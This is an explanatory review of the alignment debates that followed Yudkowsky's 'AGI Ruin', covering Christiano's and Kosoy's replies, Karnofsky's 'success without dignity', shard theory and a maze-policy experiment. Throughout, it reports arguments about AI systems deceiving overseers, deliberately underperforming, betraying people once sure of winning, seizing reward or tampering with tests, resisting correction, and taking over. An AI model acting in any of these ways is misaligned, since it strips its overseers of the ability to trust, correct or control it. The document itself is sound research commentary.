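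Other readers described stronger reactions. One wrote that the April post "literally brought me to tears" and asked how to live with the idea of doom. A climate activist answered that their own movement had learned to treat burnout as a practical problem, and that people didn't need optimism to keep going. A commenter on Christiano's June reply mentioned several people who were "pretty down" after Yudkowsky's recent posts and felt much better when they heard that Christiano's own figure was 20%. Someone else said "a period of mourning and acceptance" in 2017 had been important, but didn't recommend that mood for day-to-day work.

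These people chose to comment, so their accounts can't show how common distress was. But there was some demand for help. A guide to "confronting doom" appeared on LessWrong on 13 April, and a collection of mental health resources for people worried about alignment followed in 2023. Not everyone felt worse. One researcher working on shard theory had expected something bleak from Yudkowsky, but felt relieved after reading "AGI Ruin" and finding no new obstacles in it.

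### What Christiano accepted

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published on 19 June, listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He said he was stating most of the disagreements without argument.

Christiano agreed with the pessimists on points that would alarm most people outside the field. He thought AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He didn't expect a clear warning beforehand that would convince everyone. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, and watching the response to COVID had made him less confident. He expected the world to become unrecognisable within years of AI's first large effects, and thought it might take only months.

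Christiano also accepted much of the technical case. He thought there was probably no reward signal usable in training that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily clever AI maximize. He agreed that an AI learns facts about the world more reliably than it learns to be nice. If engineers train it on examples of someone trying to be kind, the examples will contain mistakes, and the AI will predict them best by modelling the person who produced them, mistakes included, rather than by becoming kind. Christiano also endorsed Yudkowsky's April advice to work on improving the log odds of survival and not to assume that alignment will turn out easy in some particular way.

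### Where Christiano thought the argument failed

Christiano agreed that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", but accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures beforehand. He wrote that researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, and standards for understanding neural networks that they couldn't yet meet, so they could tell whether they were improving. He thought alignment was unusual because companies could build valuable products without solving it, and that this made the problem vastly harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

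The accusation is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems. But he doubted that the lessons would hold for stronger ones. To benefit from them, he argued, researchers would have to foresee all the lethal problems, reproduce them early in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on the stronger systems. Yudkowsky also guessed that about half of the problems would first appear in systems already able to deceive. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they fail to solve it, he argued, the later problems make no difference, because everyone dies anyway, and if they succeed, they can go on to study the rest. This answers the objection that many problems will appear late, but it doesn't settle whether a cure for deception in a weak system would work in a much stronger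 one.

Many of Christiano's other disagreements with Yudkowsky rested on his expectation that progress would be gradual. He thought no foreseeable way of building AI required the drastic shift from low to high intelligence that Yudkowsky feared, because developers could keep training a system while its intelligence gradually increased. He expected AI to improve AI much as human researchers do, getting slowly better at it, with no crucial threshold. He thought that by the time any system could wipe people out with nanotechnology, earlier ones would have transformed research or killed everyone by more mundane means. He doubted that a powerful AI could hide its abilities, because gradient descent selects against systems that don't do impressive-looking things.

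Two objections to this seem serious. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who later reviewed the post, noted that an AI trained on a subject with plenty of data might still deliberately fail on a subject with very little. A commenter argued that the shift to worry about is from cooperation to betrayal. If an AI betrays people only once it is confident of winning, developers never get an earlier betrayal to train against, however smoothly its abilities grow.

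Christiano also preferred a different analogy from biology, comparing training to animal breeding because developers, unlike natural selection, can choose what they reward. He thought that humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. Nobody has run this experiment, and one otherwise sympathetic researcher was unsure what to expect from it.

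Christiano was more hopeful than Yudkowsky about getting help from AI. Yudkowsky had claimed that no plan from an AI could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check. Christiano answered that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. He expected AI systems to start suggesting ideas and spotting flaws in them well before they could double the pace of AI research, and he thought that by then they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He conceded that AIs might fail at alignment just as people had. Kosoy worried that AI might help much more with making AI powerful than with aligning it, because it may be easier to write down a precise target for the former.

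Christiano called the idea of a "pivotal act" misguided, arguing that aligned AI systems could make the world safer without any single decisive act. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the "free energy", meaning the opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He also thought the idea was politically naive, because a company powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought a conventional policy change would be unusual by historical standards, but still much more likely than Yudkowsky considered survival to be.

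One good reply to the "free energy" argument was that people may not trust even a well-behaved AI to secure their nuclear weapons or release defensive nanomachines across national borders. A hostile AI would act without their permission, so some opportunities might stay open to it even if the aligned systems were just as capable.

### An argument about confidence

Christiano's most persistent complaint was that Yudkowsky was much more confident than his arguments justified. He thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility was only weak evidence that none exists. Society had put very little effort into alignment, and he thought MIRI would also fail at most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. Christiano argued that if twenty years of evidence really supported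 Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should produce better forecasts than other people's. He offered to make competing predictions on any question Yudkowsky thought relevant.

He also disputed that the list proved nobody else could do such work. His group, the Alignment Research Center, had published a report on getting an AI to reveal what it knows. By his count, the report described at least ten difficulties as severe as those on Yudkowsky's list, about half of which the list didn't include.

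Several researchers agreed with Christiano in the comments on his post. One who had debated Yudkowsky wrote that Yudkowsky would have found his central ideas easier to explain if he understood them well enough to justify his confidence. Another had privately written a similar list of disagreements, which led Yudkowsky to ask, "Why privately?!" LessWrong's curators promoted Christiano's post partly because Yudkowsky's views "do not reflect a consensus".

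A different commenter accepted most of Christiano's disagreements but was still much more worried than he was, because they expected AI to arrive sooner. Christiano gave about a 15% chance of a "singularity", or runaway technological change, by 2030 and 40% by 2040. On that forecast, the commenter wrote, the field would probably have another decade or more to grow, with smaller disasters as warnings. Someone who put the chance at 50% by 2030 would expect the field to have much less time.

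### Prosers and Poets

Kosoy wrote her review of Christiano's post for LessWrong's annual retrospective, which covered posts from 2022. She divided the field into "Prosers", named after prosaic alignment, and "Poets". Prosers tend to be more hopeful, expect gradual progress and prefer to reproduce problems in the laboratory. Poets tend to be gloomier, take sudden progress more seriously and want to solve problems in theory before they appear. She called Christiano and most safety researchers in industry Prosers, and Yudkowsky and herself Poets. She was more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because she expected AGI to take longer and had hopes for her own research.

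Christiano had once modelled technological growth with the equation dx/dt = x², in which the level of technology, x, rises faster the higher it already is. The solution is a hyperbola, a smooth curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. In her criticism of gradual progress, Kosoy proposed two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in ordinary ways and one for AI designed to improve itself, with actual progress following whichever is higher.

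Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ordinary curve is 20/(20 − t) and the self-improvement curve is 2/(11 − t), with t in years. The ordinary curve starts at 1 and the other at about 0.18, so people have little reason to notice the second one until the two meet in year 10, at a level of 2. The level doesn't jump then, but its growth rises from 0.2 a year to 2 a year, and the explosion moves from year 20 to year 11. Ten years of steady progress would have given no warning of this. The model doesn't prove that a second curve exists, though. Kosoy expected one because of her own theoretical work.

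Kosoy also doubted the Prosers' safety proposals. Several of them depend on an AI that imitates people, in the hope that it will stay about as safe as they are. But ordinary imitation training, she argued, doesn't indicate which features matter, so the model learns to copy someone's spelling and style as well as their correct answers. An AI aimed directly at the task would need fewer resources. Developers can close the gap by adding reinforcement learning, but then the AI is no longer a simulation of a human, and the original safety argument no longer applies. Kosoy was also sceptical of dividing a hard problem into small steps for people to check. She argued that this works for formal proofs, but that a reader may need to see all of a complicated informal argument to judge any part of it.

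She agreed with Christiano that Yudkowsky often made confident claims on thin arguments, but she found a "missing mood" in Christiano's own post. She imagined a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to direct the blast away from Earth, using a theory nobody fully understands. People would tell the company to stop without needing proof that the plan would fail. A reader who thinks Yudkowsky overconfident can still accept the comparison, because it supports caution even if the probability of catastrophe is far lower than he believed.

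Kosoy described Christiano as someone who thinks there is a plan. Christiano had been more guarded in the comments under *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He wrote that researchers didn't really have a plan that would stand up to scrutiny with an acceptable chance of success, but he didn't think surviving worlds usually have one either. Another researcher made the same point using the example of the Wright brothers, whose plan for flight wouldn't have met Yudkowsky's standard.

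Yudkowsky rejected the label in his reply to the review. He didn't believe that theorists could solve alignment on paper or that experimenters could solve it by adjusting weak systems. He wanted humanity to "back off and augment" its own intelligence first. When someone asked how the enhanced humans would solve the problem, he said that he had guesses, but that any group still needing his hints should "wait and augment harder". One reader found this unhelpfully coy. His position was further from both camps than Kosoy's scheme suggests, since he had given up on the work of both.

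### How much of the list did other readers accept?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was much closer to Yudkowsky's view. In *On AGI Ruin* (2022), he warned readers that he didn't work in AI safety and lacked technical knowledge. He reduced Yudkowsky's list to ten claims and accepted most of them, often with the words "Yes, obviously." He also concluded that safety research had so far done more harm than good because much of it made AI more capable, a point he thought Yudkowsky had left unsaid.

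Mowshowitz was least convinced that five more groups could build a lethal AGI within two years of the first. He could imagine a leading group that kept an important insight to itself or was more competent than its rivals. Anyone who stole its code might not know how to use it. A longer lead would relieve some of the time pressure on alignment.

He also had smaller doubts. He doubted that deception was an advanced ability that would appear only in a superintelligence, since people, dogs and cats all deceive. He pointed out that a mathematician can check a proof that only a much better mathematician could have found. He also thought an AI that told its human judges what they liked to hear might make errors that people could survive, provided it wasn't following a long-term strategy to win their approval. But he added that even if all his hopeful doubts were right, the probability of doom would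 still be unacceptable.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collected the views of eight researchers, which were more mixed. They largely agreed that AI ability won't naturally stop at the human level, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that training on the right target doesn't guarantee the right goal. They also largely agreed that corrigibility tends to conflict with single-minded planning, though some hoped to avoid building AI that plans this way. They disagreed most with the need for a pivotal act and with the claim that a world that survives must already have a plan. One researcher expected most of humanity to oppose the few people who wanted to build a very ambitious AGI, which would make preventing catastrophe a broad political effort.

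The team itself pointed out that respondents often agreed with a statement but not with how much danger it implied, and that a single score couldn't record both. One respondent, for example, "mostly agreed" that nobody can retry a fatal failure but called the point misleading for the reason Christiano had given. The eight were only part of the team and didn't speak for DeepMind. Even so, their answers show how people who build these systems could accept many of the lethalities without accepting the conclusion.

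Rohin Shah, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2021 and now leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, later expressed a similar view in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He said he knew of "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems will end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default. But he found the suggestive arguments strong enough to justify a large effort to prevent this, and said that was why he worked on the problem.

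### Success without dignity

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reversed Yudkowsky's phrase and argued that "success without dignity" was possible. He thought humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He accepted that things would look like a "dumpster fire", with gaps in the rules and careless people inside the best companies, but he thought flawed safeguards might still work, just as a mosquito net with holes may still prevent malaria.

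Karnofsky's story starts with AI systems at roughly human level, which he thought might be fiendishly hard to align or no problem at all. A model that had learned mostly by predicting text would already have a good grasp of what people mean, so a fairly small amount of further training might make it do what its supervisors intended. Companies could add simple checks, such as training other AIs to argue that a system is dangerous and rewarding them when human judges found their arguments sound. If this produced many safe AIs and only a few dangerous ones, people could use the safe ones to study alignment, watch for threats and persuade governments to act.

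He listed three ways this could go wrong. AI might race past human level before anyone had safe systems to help, human-level ability might bring dangerous ambitions, or a few hostile AIs might do more damage than many friendly ones could prevent. He considered each less than 50% likely, but if each had a 40% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 78%. His argument therefore counts against near-certain doom but is compatible with quite a high p(doom).

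Yudkowsky had placed humanity on the flat bottom of the success curve, where a little progress barely changes the odds. Karnofsky thought it was somewhere in the middle, where every bit of progress helps, so even unglamorous work such as building a good reputation with regulators seemed worth doing. He suspected that some people found the gloomier view convenient because it excused them from that work and let them wait for a brilliant idea, though he admitted that he didn't normally like making such accusations.

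## What is shard theory, and why did it make some researchers less worried?

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued with the pessimists about how training gives an AI its goals, whereas Christiano and Karnofsky mostly argued with Yudkowsky about the odds of catastrophe. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University. They called their account shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that past reward has built up and that becomes active only in certain situations. On this view, people's values consist of many shards.

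### Was it a reaction to the 2022 posts?

The first shard theory posts appeared in July 2022, about a month after Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin". *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) collected them in a series that included Pope's attack on the analogy between evolution and AI training. Turner's best-known essay, on whether AI systems will want reward, also came out in July. He later wrote that he'd had to call out a mistaken argument in "AGI Ruin" because nobody else had.

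The published work was therefore partly a reply to Yudkowsky, but some of its ideas had other sources. Turner credited his July essay to many conversations in which Pope had challenged his assumptions, and several of the early posts are about how the human brain learns, which "AGI Ruin" hardly discusses. In August, David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) presented the theory as a research programme to explain how an agent's history of rewards shapes its values, in both people and machines.

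### From a sip of juice to a value

Shard theory assumes that genes give the brain rough wiring, a way of learning and some simple reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar, but do not specify people's values. The brain then learns to predict its next sensory inputs, while rewards adjust what it does.

Pope and Turner gave the example of a baby who grabs at a juice pouch and gets a mouthful. The taste sets off the sugar circuit, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that led to the juice, a step called credit assignment. After a few repetitions, the baby reaches for any pouch it sees. It now has a juice shard, which has little effect when nothing nearby suggests juice.

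As the baby learns more about the world, it forms a concept of juice as something that stays in the fridge when the door is shut. The juice shard attaches to this concept and begins to affect plans, such as crawling to the kitchen. Pope and Turner said that shards "bid" for plans, which only means that an active juice shard makes plans leading to juice more likely to be chosen. Other shards make other plans more likely. If a visitor arrives, the baby may drop the juice, crawl over to the visitor and then return to the juice, which would be odd behaviour for a planner with one fixed goal.

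The child now values juice, but doesn't necessarily value the reward signal, which it has never heard of. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises a similar account of friendship. Seeing a friend smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. This example matters more for alignment than the juice one, because a crude signal has taught somebody to care about another person.

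### Reward as a chisel

Textbooks often describe reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward. Many researchers inferred that a clever enough AI would want reward for its own sake and would seize control of whatever produced it, a behaviour they call wireheading. Turner (2022) disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that training would not usually produce a "reward optimizer", which he defined as an agent that would reliably choose reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

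His argument is easiest to see in the simplest form of the methods he had in mind, called policy gradient methods:

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the numbers in the network, and π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant that scales the change. The last term is the direction in which to change the numbers so that this action becomes more likely. Doubling the reward doubles the change. The training rule uses R, but the formula doesn't require the finished network to contain any idea of reward. Turner compared reward to a chisel that carves habits of thought into the network.

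In another of Turner's examples, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's decisions depend on things like seeing rubbish and moving its arm, so training strengthens those. Later the robot works out that it could press the button itself. Turner argued that it wouldn't particularly want to, and that it might realize that doing so would make it care about buttons and leave rubbish on the floor.

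An obvious reply is that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward. Turner answered that it selects equally for systems that seek anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, a system that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. A critic countered that this becomes less convincing as training broadens, because few things other than reward itself accompany reward in tasks as different as solving mazes, writing sonnets and collecting rubbish. Another researcher argued that developers will notice reward-seeking and change the training to avoid it. The critic replied that the developers' own tests would then act as a second reward.

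Turner later narrowed his claims. In November 2022 he withdrew the statement that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it, because this isn't true of policy gradient methods in general. He wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In 2023 he added that the essay was about one family of training methods. He had said in the original essay that he had not yet analysed what happens when developers start with a trained language model, a gap that became important later.

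### Why a flawed reward might be enough

The distinction between outer target and inner goal splits alignment into two tasks: choosing a target that is safe to pursue (outer alignment) and getting the AI to pursue exactly that target (inner alignment). In December, Turner (2022) argued in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* that each task is harder than the original problem and that neither is necessary.

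Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds, and they build a grader that scores its plans. An AI that cares about the scores will look for plans that fool the grader. Turner was 95% confident that a superintelligence could find such plans for any grader of this kind. He thought developers should instead use rewards to make the AI care about diamonds, and that the rewards don't have to describe the final goal, just as a chisel doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer can teach a dog to stand on its hind legs by first giving it treats for just lifting its front paws.

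Turner supported this by describing human values such as loyalty, altruism and love of family as inner alignment failures, by the usual definition. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising the activity of his reward circuits. He learned his loyalty through those circuits, but it now leads him away from what they reward. If Turner is right, the only process known to have produced human values is one that alignment researchers were trying to prevent.

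This also makes the target look less fragile. Turner expected an AI to end up with many values, as people do, and didn't think all of them had to be good. If an AI cared about both people and paperclips, it could protect people and make paperclips. He compared this AI to a shopper who wants bananas and apples and can buy both on one trip.

### The step from human values to safe AI

In the hopeful argument, ordinary people learn to care about others through a fairly simple process, even though their reward circuits are crude. Developers train language models in a roughly similar way, mostly by prediction, with some reward added afterwards, so flawed rewards might teach an AI to care about people too. If researchers can find out which rewards lead to which values, they can choose training that gives an AI acceptable values, and the AI will then try to keep them as it becomes more capable.

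The weakest step is the claim that researchers can choose the right training and that the results will last. Turner himself called predicting how an AI's training will carry over to new situations the "bottleneck hard problem". Yudkowsky argued from the single case of evolution, while Turner pointed to billions of people who grew up without becoming reward maximisers. But those people have very similar reward circuits, so in one respect they are also a single case, one design tried billions of times. We know from them that such a process can produce kindness, but not how far a designer can change the rewards before the kindness disappears.

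Pope acknowledged this limit in an interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research. He said that shard theory cannot rule out evil AI because "some humans are evil". He concluded from the theory that developers were not "doomed just from the start" by the kind of training they use. He became more hopeful because complicated values can come from a simple process, and because successful AI training had turned out to be so similar to learning in the brain. For the same reason, he rejected the view that OpenAI's work on RLHF was fake alignment research.

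The rest of Pope's optimism came from other beliefs about machine learning. He thought the "tricky and worrisome part" was getting a model to want to stay good in future, but he expected networks to learn this fairly easily. Networks favour simple patterns, he argued, and a general wish to stay good is simpler than knowing what is good in every case. Similarly, he argued that always being honest is a simpler rule than lying whenever the model expects to get away with it. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, replied that "always do what people rate highly" is also a simple rule, and that a model would need an extra rule to notice when people's ratings are wrong. Pope accepted that training would push models towards what people rate highly, but doubted that this would make them want to seize the rating system.

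Pope had also informally tested several OpenAI models by telling them that they were considering experimental brain surgery on someone and had simulated the patient's reaction. The simulated patient would never have agreed beforehand, but was delighted afterwards and urged the AI to go ahead. The two oldest models approved the surgery and a later one hesitated. GPT-4, released in 2023, recognised the change in the patient's preferences as a reason for alarm. The later models were clearly better at reasoning about changes in values, although a model can give the right answer in conversation without acting on it.

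Proponents of shard theory still had worries. Pope noted that Turner's robot would probably want control of the reward button after all, to stop anyone from changing its values. The same motive would protect good values, but it would also lead a robot with bad values to resist correction, as Yudkowsky expected.

### Does the theory describe people?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that many human values are highly heritable, which seems to conflict with the claim that people learn them from scratch. The theory's defenders replied that he had misunderstood them. They meant that the detailed connections within the brain's learning regions start out close to random. In their view, genes can still affect the brain's overall layout and its reward circuits, and those circuits can change with age, as at puberty.

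Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain might guide the design of AI, agreed with much of this but described the inherited part more carefully. In his model, a large part of the brain learns from scratch while a smaller part steers it. For example, the facial expression and feeling of disgust are innate, but people learn the concept of disgust and which situations disgust them, though some tastes and smells trigger it directly. If kindness depends on similar inherited reactions, imitating how people learn won't be enough, and AI developers will also have to supply something that does the same job as those reactions. *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) argued that the theory resembles what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out "top-down" influences in the brain, which may make values less tied to particular situations.

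Shard theory also lacked a precise definition of a shard and a procedure for finding one in a network, so a supporter could attribute almost any behaviour to some shard. Pope conceded that most of the theory's successes were "retrodictions", or explanations of things people already knew. He did name one thing the theory rules out, which is people being generally anxious around tall sunflowers. No inborn reward circuit has anything to do with tall sunflowers, so the theory gives no reason to expect this anxiety, and people don't generally have it.

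### Would shards survive reflection?

The most serious objection for alignment is that a very capable AI may examine and reorganise its own shards. One critic complained that the theory explains little about how simple rules, such as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it", become shards that negotiate like rational agents.

Soares raised the objection against Turner's plan to train an AI to care about diamonds. He argued that training with diamonds alone would never make the AI able to think. Developers would have to put it in more demanding situations, and the rewards there would also strengthen other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even its interest in diamonds might be an interest in glittering things, or in being near diamonds. Once the AI began to reflect, the outcome would depend on how it settled conflicts among these goals. Soares compared this to someone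 who enjoys mocking their opponents but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is stronger, but nobody can tell from that which feeling will prevail when the person thinks it over.

Turner's idea that values can share resources is a partial answer. If several values have influence, a compromise may serve all of them while sacrificing little of each, so concern for people could survive without dominating. On his website, TurnTrout, he also argued that values don't have to be perfect, because they direct an agent's search for plans rather than being a target for the search to exploit. But he admitted that weak values can lose out. He imagined someone who avoids spiders, decides that this is silly because spiders are interesting, and goes to therapy to get rid of the fear. He didn't want an AI's concern for humans to be removed in the same way, and he had not yet worked out which motives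 would prevent that.

Pope doubted that reflection would reduce many values to one simple goal. People who think hard about what they want don't decide to turn the planet into money, and they usually care less about getting more of something once they have plenty. He predicted that an AI which pursued the same thing in every context would be useless. His example was a language model that had been trained too much to be positive and steered every conversation towards a wedding party. Filan pointed out that steering any conversation to the same topic takes some flexibility. If he is right, a system can think flexibly and still pursue a single goal, so usefulness alone won't prevent the outcome that pessimists fear.

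One response to the question *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain of thought* calls the theory "dangerously incomplete". The respondent thought the theory described existing language models fairly well, but expected more intelligence and reflection to make their successors more coherent. Pope also saw a risk in reflection, because a person can adopt a completely different moral philosophy without giving any outward sign. He was glad that GPT-4's parameters could change only through training on inputs and outputs that people can see.

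### A mouse in a maze

The programme's main experiment tested a more modest claim, that a trained network can have several goals and switch between them depending on context. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), including Turner, studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and went to the corner.

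The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reached a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. They tried to predict its choice from three distances: from the corner to the cheese, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the path. Predictions based on these distances were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance still helped predict the choice after the team allowed for the length of the path, as if seeing cheese nearby activated the mouse's pursuit of it.

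They then looked inside the network, which about halfway through represents the maze on 128 grids of numbers, called channels. On 11 of these, the high values followed the cheese. The team replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with numbers from other mazes, using 200 mazes in all. The network's preferred move at the fork changed 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but only 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mainly, but not only, the cheese's location.

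Changing one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage often sent the mouse to a chosen square, even past real cheese, but this didn't work everywhere. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, a score for how readily the mouse took the path to the chosen square averaged 0.647 when the team edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

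This is good evidence that training can produce more than one goal, each active in different conditions, but much weaker evidence about values in a powerful AI. The network was small and could not reflect, and the team chose it because it was already known to pursue an unintended goal. A pessimist can point out that the mouse was rewarded for reaching cheese but learned the wrong goal. To Pope, the mouse was mostly behaving as it had learned to, since it had always gone to the corner in training. He thought such consistency would let developers find good training methods by trial and error.

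The work soon moved on to language models. Turner's group recorded a model's internal activity for the word "good", subtracted its activity for "bad", and added the difference to its activity while it wrote a plan. This made the plans nicer, and Pope was surprised by how well it worked. Pope's group worked on automatic ways to compare a model's behaviour before and after training. If training unexpectedly made a model write more favourably about geese, for example, the method should reveal the change even if nobody had thought to check for it.

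### What Turner later said

Turner came to see the reward essay as the most important post he had written in 2022, but he stopped developing the theory in public. He had burned out before getting beyond the introductory material, and was tired of people who didn't seem to understand it telling him that everyone already knew it. He thought experiments were a better use of his time. He also became less interested in predicting which shards a network would form, because he expected the most important AI systems to be language models that other software turns into agents.

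He reassessed the essay on TurnTrout after people began asking whether "reward hacking" by newer models had refuted it. He thought it had not, because the essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal itself, while a model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended way to do the task. But he withdrew one argument, which assumed that an AI, like a child, would form other values before it learned what reward was. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

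Turner now considers reward-seeking AI more likely than he did in 2022, partly because alignment has turned out to be much easier than he expected, so it should also be easy to deliberately train a model to seek reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce such a system by itself. He would accept he was wrong if a model trained in the ordinary way chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and tried to influence the reward signal itself. A commenter on the forum version, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, agreed that current models don't appear to seek reward in that sense. But the commenter thought some of them try to "solve the task" by almost any means, including tampering with the tests, and that this could become dangerous for much the same reasons as reward-seeking.

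## What did Quintin Pope object to in Yudkowsky's case, and what was the reply?

Pope published his fullest answer to Yudkowsky in March 2023, a month after Yudkowsky had presented his argument to a general audience. On 20 February, in *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky said that AI was almost certain to end humanity. He didn't think the chatbots of the time could do it, but he expected some of the money being invested in the industry to fund something that could.

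At the end of March, Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large training runs in an article for *TIME* magazine. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, had just asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, which he thought was far too little. The day after the article appeared, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends told him people outside the technology industry were open to it. He still expected everyone to die. If he could write the law, he would exempt AI that worked only on biology, because he thought making people smarter had a real chance of going well.

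Pope answered the podcast claim by claim in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He put the chance of doom at around 5%, and complained that other optimists tended to reject Yudkowsky's conclusion without engaging with his specific arguments. He argued only that Yudkowsky had failed to show that existing alignment methods couldn't work, and didn't claim to have a new one. One commenter wrote a long series of objections, and Pope replied to many of them.

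### Would a breakthrough make the safeguards useless?

Yudkowsky doubted that the recipe behind ChatGPT, a lot of text prediction followed by a little reinforcement learning, would lead to AGI, but he feared that somebody would stumble on a much better one. Pope replied that researchers had been looking for one for years. He listed eleven attempts, including networks that edit their own parameters, networks that learn to train other networks, and simulated evolution of network designs. Most of them didn't work very well, and those that did were usually compatible with existing safety methods. The last item on his list, in which a model rewrites its own future training data, was Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for alignment. Pope expected later advances to bring "ordinary engineering challenges" and described progress since GPT-3 as fast but smooth.

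Yudkowsky's example of sudden progress was Go, where programs went from matching professionals to beating the world champion in about a year. Pope replied that DeepMind could probably take about a second to train a system that sorts lists better than any human, without showing it any lists sorted by people, but that this would not show how quickly general intelligence will arrive. He argued that performance on one narrow task often jumps, while competence across many tasks rises much more evenly.

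The commenter was more worried about what happens when a model gains a new kind of ability. If developers train a chatbot not to offend people and then teach it to design proteins, the earlier training might not stop it from accidentally killing patients. Pope thought developers could apply RLHF directly to the protein designs. If they had applied it only to the model's language, he expected the result to depend on how well the model connected words with proteins. The restraint would carry over if the model planned its designs in accurate English. If the model couldn't describe its designs accurately, the restraint might not apply to them, but planning in words would also help it less.

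This answer is reasonable for a model that reasons in words, but less so for one that becomes good at biology without doing so. RLHF also works only where somebody can tell good outputs from bad ones, as Pope acknowledged, and a human rater can't do that by looking at a protein sequence.

### The size of mind space

Yudkowsky asked his hosts to picture all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny corner. He compared people to cars of the same make and model in slightly different colours. The picture suggests that a mind from elsewhere in the sphere would be very unlike a human one.

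Pope called this "extremely misleading" because real data almost never fill the space that contains them. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it, so mathematicians would call it a manifold with an intrinsic dimension of two. Pope argued that the minds people could build in the near future also lie on a low-dimensional manifold. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers, and another in which they joined parts of separately trained networks without retraining them. He expected this manifold to pass close to human minds because the brain and the best AI systems both learn mostly by prediction, with some reinforcement, and because most of the data for training a powerful AI would come from human writing.

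The commenter accepted the geometry but thought Yudkowsky's picture still held. If minds can vary in 40 ways and humans differ from one another in only three of them, humans still occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. Pope answered that data matter much more than network design, so training on human data can bring an AI's values and behaviour surprisingly close to people's.

Pope's argument here depends mostly on the data, because points in a low-dimensional space can still be far apart. A motorway is one-dimensional, but two places on it can be 500 miles apart.

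Yudkowsky rejected the argument from data when Patel put a version of it to him. He said that an actor who plays a character doesn't turn into that character, and that a model that predicts the whole internet has to switch between millions of characters. He thought this very alien task would produce an alien mind. When Patel asked whether training on human text at least improved the odds, Yudkowsky said it might improve them tenfold, but they would be "0%" either way.

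They also disagreed about what a text predictor would want. Yudkowsky's "wild guess" on the podcast was that a powerful one might come to like tiny things that count as human by its own definition but are easier to predict. Pope replied that GPT models predict text, but there was no sign that they wanted to. He compared them to water, which runs downhill but doesn't dig its lakebeds deeper to get lower. He added that people's brains constantly learn to predict what they will see, yet nobody sits in a dark room to make the predictions come true. He later admitted that he had overstated the human case, since people may come to dislike unpredictable surroundings. Even so, his examples are a good reason not to infer a system's goal from its training task, though they don't show which goals it will have instead.

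### Copying a strawberry

Yudkowsky told the hosts that he would find it harder to get an AI to copy a strawberry down to the level of cells, without destroying the world as a side effect, than to teach it basic morality.

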